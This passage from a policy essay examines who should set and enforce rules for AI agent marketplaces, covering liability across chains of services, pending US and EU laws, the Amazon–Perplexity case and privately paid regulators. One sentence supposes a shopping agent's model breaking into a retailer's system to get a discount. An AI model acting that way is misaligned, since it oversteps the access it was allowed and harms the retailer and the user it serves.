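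LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources. A system may pursue a poor substitute for what people want, as when a ranking rewards clicks instead of reliable machines. The people who depend on it may be unable to see what it does. They may also want different things from one another. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the others. If the programmer published every payment, retailers and shoppers would still disagree about which machine should come first.

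The more people a system has to serve, the fewer values they all share, until almost none remain except ideas such as fairness that are too vague to build into software. If each of 50 people independently accepted 90% of 1,000 proposed rules, only about five rules would have everyone's consent. Real opinions overlap far more than this, and almost everybody objects to theft, so a market of strangers could probably agree on a few rules, but someone would also have to be able to check them.

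| Norm | How widely people agree | How easily an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steal passwords or money | Almost everyone | Often possible by running the code, though scanners miss many cases |
| Don't help anyone make a nerve agent | Almost everyone | Test requests can expose a willing service, but missing one may be enough for disaster |
| Don't hide payments for ranking | Most people | Requires payment records |
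| Delete personal data after use | Most people, though they differ on the time limit | Requires access to the server |
| Don't produce sexual content for adults | People disagree deeply | Usually easy |
| Don't favour one political side | People disagree about what this means | Hard, because there is no accepted measure of balance |

Gatekeepers tend to enforce the norms they can check. Pressure from payment firms led online stores to remove lawful adult games, while hidden payments for ranking go largely unpoliced, though they probably bother far more people. A market that leaves enforcement to gatekeepers may therefore enforce some contested norms more strictly than shared ones.

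### A thin floor and what it leaves out

One response is to make only a few rules binding on everyone and let communities and users add their own. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers a basis for this view. It points out that what is appropriate depends on the setting, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service agent. In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Leibo and other colleagues reject the assumption that people would converge on the same values if they reasoned well enough. They favour several overlapping authorities and AI systems that communities can adapt to their own norms.

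The rules shared by the whole marketplace might ban little more than fraud and malware. A school could then run a registry that excludes sexual content, while a group of artists could run one that allows it. A shopper could tell her agent to avoid any service that keeps her data. Nobody would have to decide for everyone whether erotic fiction is acceptable, and a service that one community rejected could still find customers in another.

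A community's rules mainly protect its own members. The users of a site that makes fake nudes may be happy with its rules, but the women in the pictures never joined. LaCroix distinguishes the people who build, sell or use a system from the people it affects, and expects the most serious misalignment where these groups don't overlap. Price collusion is similar, since it can benefit every seller in a market at the buyers' expense. A minimum set of rules that covers only fraud and malware would miss both harms.

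It seems better to base the floor on who gets hurt. Communities can set their own rules for what consenting adults do among themselves, but a rule that protects outsiders has to bind everyone, or offenders will gather wherever it doesn't apply. This adds more rules to the floor, and people will argue about what counts as harm to outsiders. Legislatures can settle those arguments and revise the answer later. For example, the American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

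### What a court can do that a gatekeeper can't

In 2020 the American website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle an FTC complaint that alleged the site sold places in its loan rankings while telling readers that money didn't affect the rankings. This is almost exactly what the programmer did. No scanner or test purchase would reveal that breach, but the FTC can order a company to hand over its contracts and payment records.

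The European Union has expressly banned undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results since 2022. The ban refers to a consumer's search, so a court may have to decide whether a query from a shopper's agent counts as one.

Courts can also take more from an offender than a marketplace can. If the programmer can buy a new name for $200, a ban that follows half of all breaches deters only breaches worth up to $100 to him. Adding $10,000 in damages to each ban would raise that limit to $5,100. But damages work only if he can be identified, which requires a verified owner, and if he has $10,000 in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment.

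The law can also protect companies that block a harmful service. Zango, an American software company, sued the security firm Kaspersky for blocking its programs. An appeals court ruled against Zango in 2009 because US law protects companies that help users filter out material they consider objectionable. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court held that this protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. A law on emergency halts could similarly protect operators who block a tool on agreed evidence of an attack, but leave them liable if they use a halt against a rival.

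### Five services and a flooded kitchen

The shopper asks for a washing machine with a valve that shuts off the water if a hose bursts. Five services contribute to the purchase, but the machine that arrives has no such valve. A hose bursts, and repairs cost $6,000.

| Service | What went wrong | What she would have to show | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-data tool | It listed an optional valve as standard | The comparison service used this entry | The makers of both services |
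| Comparison service | It ranked the machine first for money | An honest ranking would have led to a different purchase | The programmer and the retailer |
| Shopping agent | It didn't check the manual | A reasonably careful agent would have checked | The agent's maker |
| Retailer's agent | It confirmed that the machine had the valve | The shopping agent relied on this answer | The retailer and the shopping agent's maker |
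| Installer's booking agent | It left out a hose test | A test would have found the weak hose | Perhaps nobody, once the hose is gone |

Her simplest claim is against the retailer, which sold her a machine that didn't match its description. She wouldn't have to work out what happened in the rest of the chain, and the retailer couldn't easily blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

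If the retailer has gone bankrupt, she has to prove that another service's fault caused the flood. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the fault, and in most American civil cases she only needs to show that her account is more likely than not. This is difficult to show against the comparison service, because the machine might have ranked first even without the service's fault.

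An expert could rerun the purchase to find out. Suppose the shopping agent picks this machine in 90 of 100 runs with the paid ranking, and in 40 of 100 with an honest one. If the paid ranking never stopped the agent from picking a machine it would otherwise have picked, the payment accounts for 50 of the 90 choices, or 56%, and she narrowly wins. If the agent picked the machine in 50 runs with the honest ranking, the figure would be 44% and she would get nothing. The expert would also need the same model, instructions and product data as on the day of the purchase, and the companies may have replaced them all. LaCroix uses the term non-verifiability for this kind of problem, where people may be able to see what happened but not prove it to a court.

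A victim can't prove who harmed her when several services could have done it and nothing distinguishes them. If all five services held the shopper's email address and one leaked it, each is 20% likely to be responsible, so she can't win against any of them. Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof in such cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and California's supreme court made each prove that his shot wasn't the one that hit. But both hunters had been careless, whereas four of the five services did nothing wrong. The shopper's agent could avoid the problem by giving each service a different email address, so that a leaked address would identify its source.

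Several proposals would make it easier to recover damages. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted two bills for American states that take nearly opposite approaches. One, the *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), would allow joint and several liability among the companies in the chain behind a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). A victim could collect the full amount from any liable company, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. This would protect the shopper if the programmer had no money. It would also give large companies a reason to refuse small suppliers, much as banks refuse sellers they consider risky.

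For catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute would instead hold the model's developer responsible. Under its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. They would still need to connect the harm to the model. According to the institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), companies further down the chain would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them. Developers would therefore pay for harm from uses they may be unable to see or stop.

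The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Both victims and attorneys general could sue developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. According to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, victims would have to prove in most defective design claims that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk. This test works better for a single faulty product than for a chain in which each program did roughly what its maker intended.

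### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage common standards for agents, including security and identity standards. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Courts could use them as a benchmark for what a careful agent maker does, but NIST can't fine or exclude anyone who ignores them.

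*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) compares the initiative with four other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and concludes that a network that followed all five would still lack the institutions to coordinate them. This conclusion rests on a list of sixteen institutions derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. A software market may not need all sixteen, which include "kinship and socialization". But Ruan is right that some existing rules assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal, and an open network may have neither.

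Congress is considering binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For example, if the model behind the shopping agent broke into a retailer's system to get a discount, the retailer could have a claim against the model's developer. The provision wouldn't help much against the programmer, because he sells places in his ranking on purpose and doesn't develop frontier models.

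In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), one sponsor calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could adopt stronger protections. The other two bills also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a thin floor with local additions, except that a company can't opt out of the additions in a state where it does business.

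The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, contact details and identification before letting them sell to consumers. Platforms must also explain removals and let people appeal them, which is more than card networks offer a developer whose game is removed from a store. But most of these duties don't apply to small companies, and a registry of free skills may not count as a marketplace because nobody buys anything there.

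The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, deals more directly with chains of services. It treats software as a product, lets victims collect the full amount from any liable company, and allows courts to presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. It could help someone whose kitchen was flooded, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. A shopper who overpaid because of a biased ranking, or whose address leaked, would have to rely on another law.

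### Laws that keep gates open

Gatekeepers can enforce norms only if they are free to refuse a service, and competition law often limits that freedom. For example, the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let users install apps from outside its own store. In February 2025 an independent iPhone store in the EU released Hot Tub, a pornography app that Apple's own store would have rejected. Apple objected that such apps put users, especially children, at risk, and said the law forced it to allow them.

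The Act still lets Apple take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the phone itself. Apple can therefore stop malware from other stores but can't extend its ban on pornography to them. This is close to a thin floor enacted in law, with the same gap. An app that makes fake nudes doesn't endanger the phone, so other laws have to protect the people in the pictures.

Regulators have begun to apply competition law to AI services. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. Gatekeepers can use the same power to exclude a dangerous service or a competitor, and outsiders may find it hard to tell why a service was excluded.

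### Whether a shop may refuse an agent

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has tested this power. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold and then threw it out on 4 August.

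The case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the shopper's browser loads each page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper was accessing the site and that the assistant was only her tool. They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

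This was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling is narrow, and McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws. The judges might also see an agent differently if it ran on its maker's servers and contacted the shop from there.

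Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law.

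For now, a shop in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit can try to block agents and can forbid them in its terms of service, but it has little recourse under hacking law against an agent like Perplexity's. Enforcing the terms under contract law is awkward, because they bind Amazon's customers, and suing customers would be bad for business. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could get into legal trouble by accident if every website had its own rules about access.

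Amazon has a legitimate interest in protecting its customers' passwords. It also earns money from advertising, and Jones Day reports that Perplexity argued the lawsuit was an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines that business. A law could separate these interests by letting shops require agents to identify themselves and handle passwords safely, while making shops admit every agent that meets those requirements. Someone independent would then have to certify the agents.

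### Regulators that companies pay

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed private regulators for this kind of work. Under their plan in *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

1. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraud in purchases by agents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
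3. Each company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fall short.

Private regulators could hire technical experts more easily than most governments can, and competition would encourage them to find cheaper and better methods. Several countries could also license the same regulator, which would suit a market that crosses borders.

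The main objection is that companies might choose the least demanding regulator. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this concern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

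This is encouraging for independent audits, but Hadfield and Clark's regulators are supposed to compete because companies choose among them, and random assignment removes that choice. If companies keep it, the government has to catch lenient regulators itself by measuring outcomes.

American policy is moving towards private auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would prevent a company from withholding the fee after a bad result, but if the company also picks its evaluator, it could choose a more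 lenient one next time.

How well a government could supervise private regulators depends on the norm being enforced. It could compare the rates of payment fraud among the agents that each regulator approved. Complaints would be much less useful for detecting hidden payments for ranking, so the government would have to inspect a sample of companies' accounts itself. Every regulator would have a perfect record on preventing a catastrophe that no AI service has yet caused, so the government could not use those records to tell strict regulators from lenient ones.
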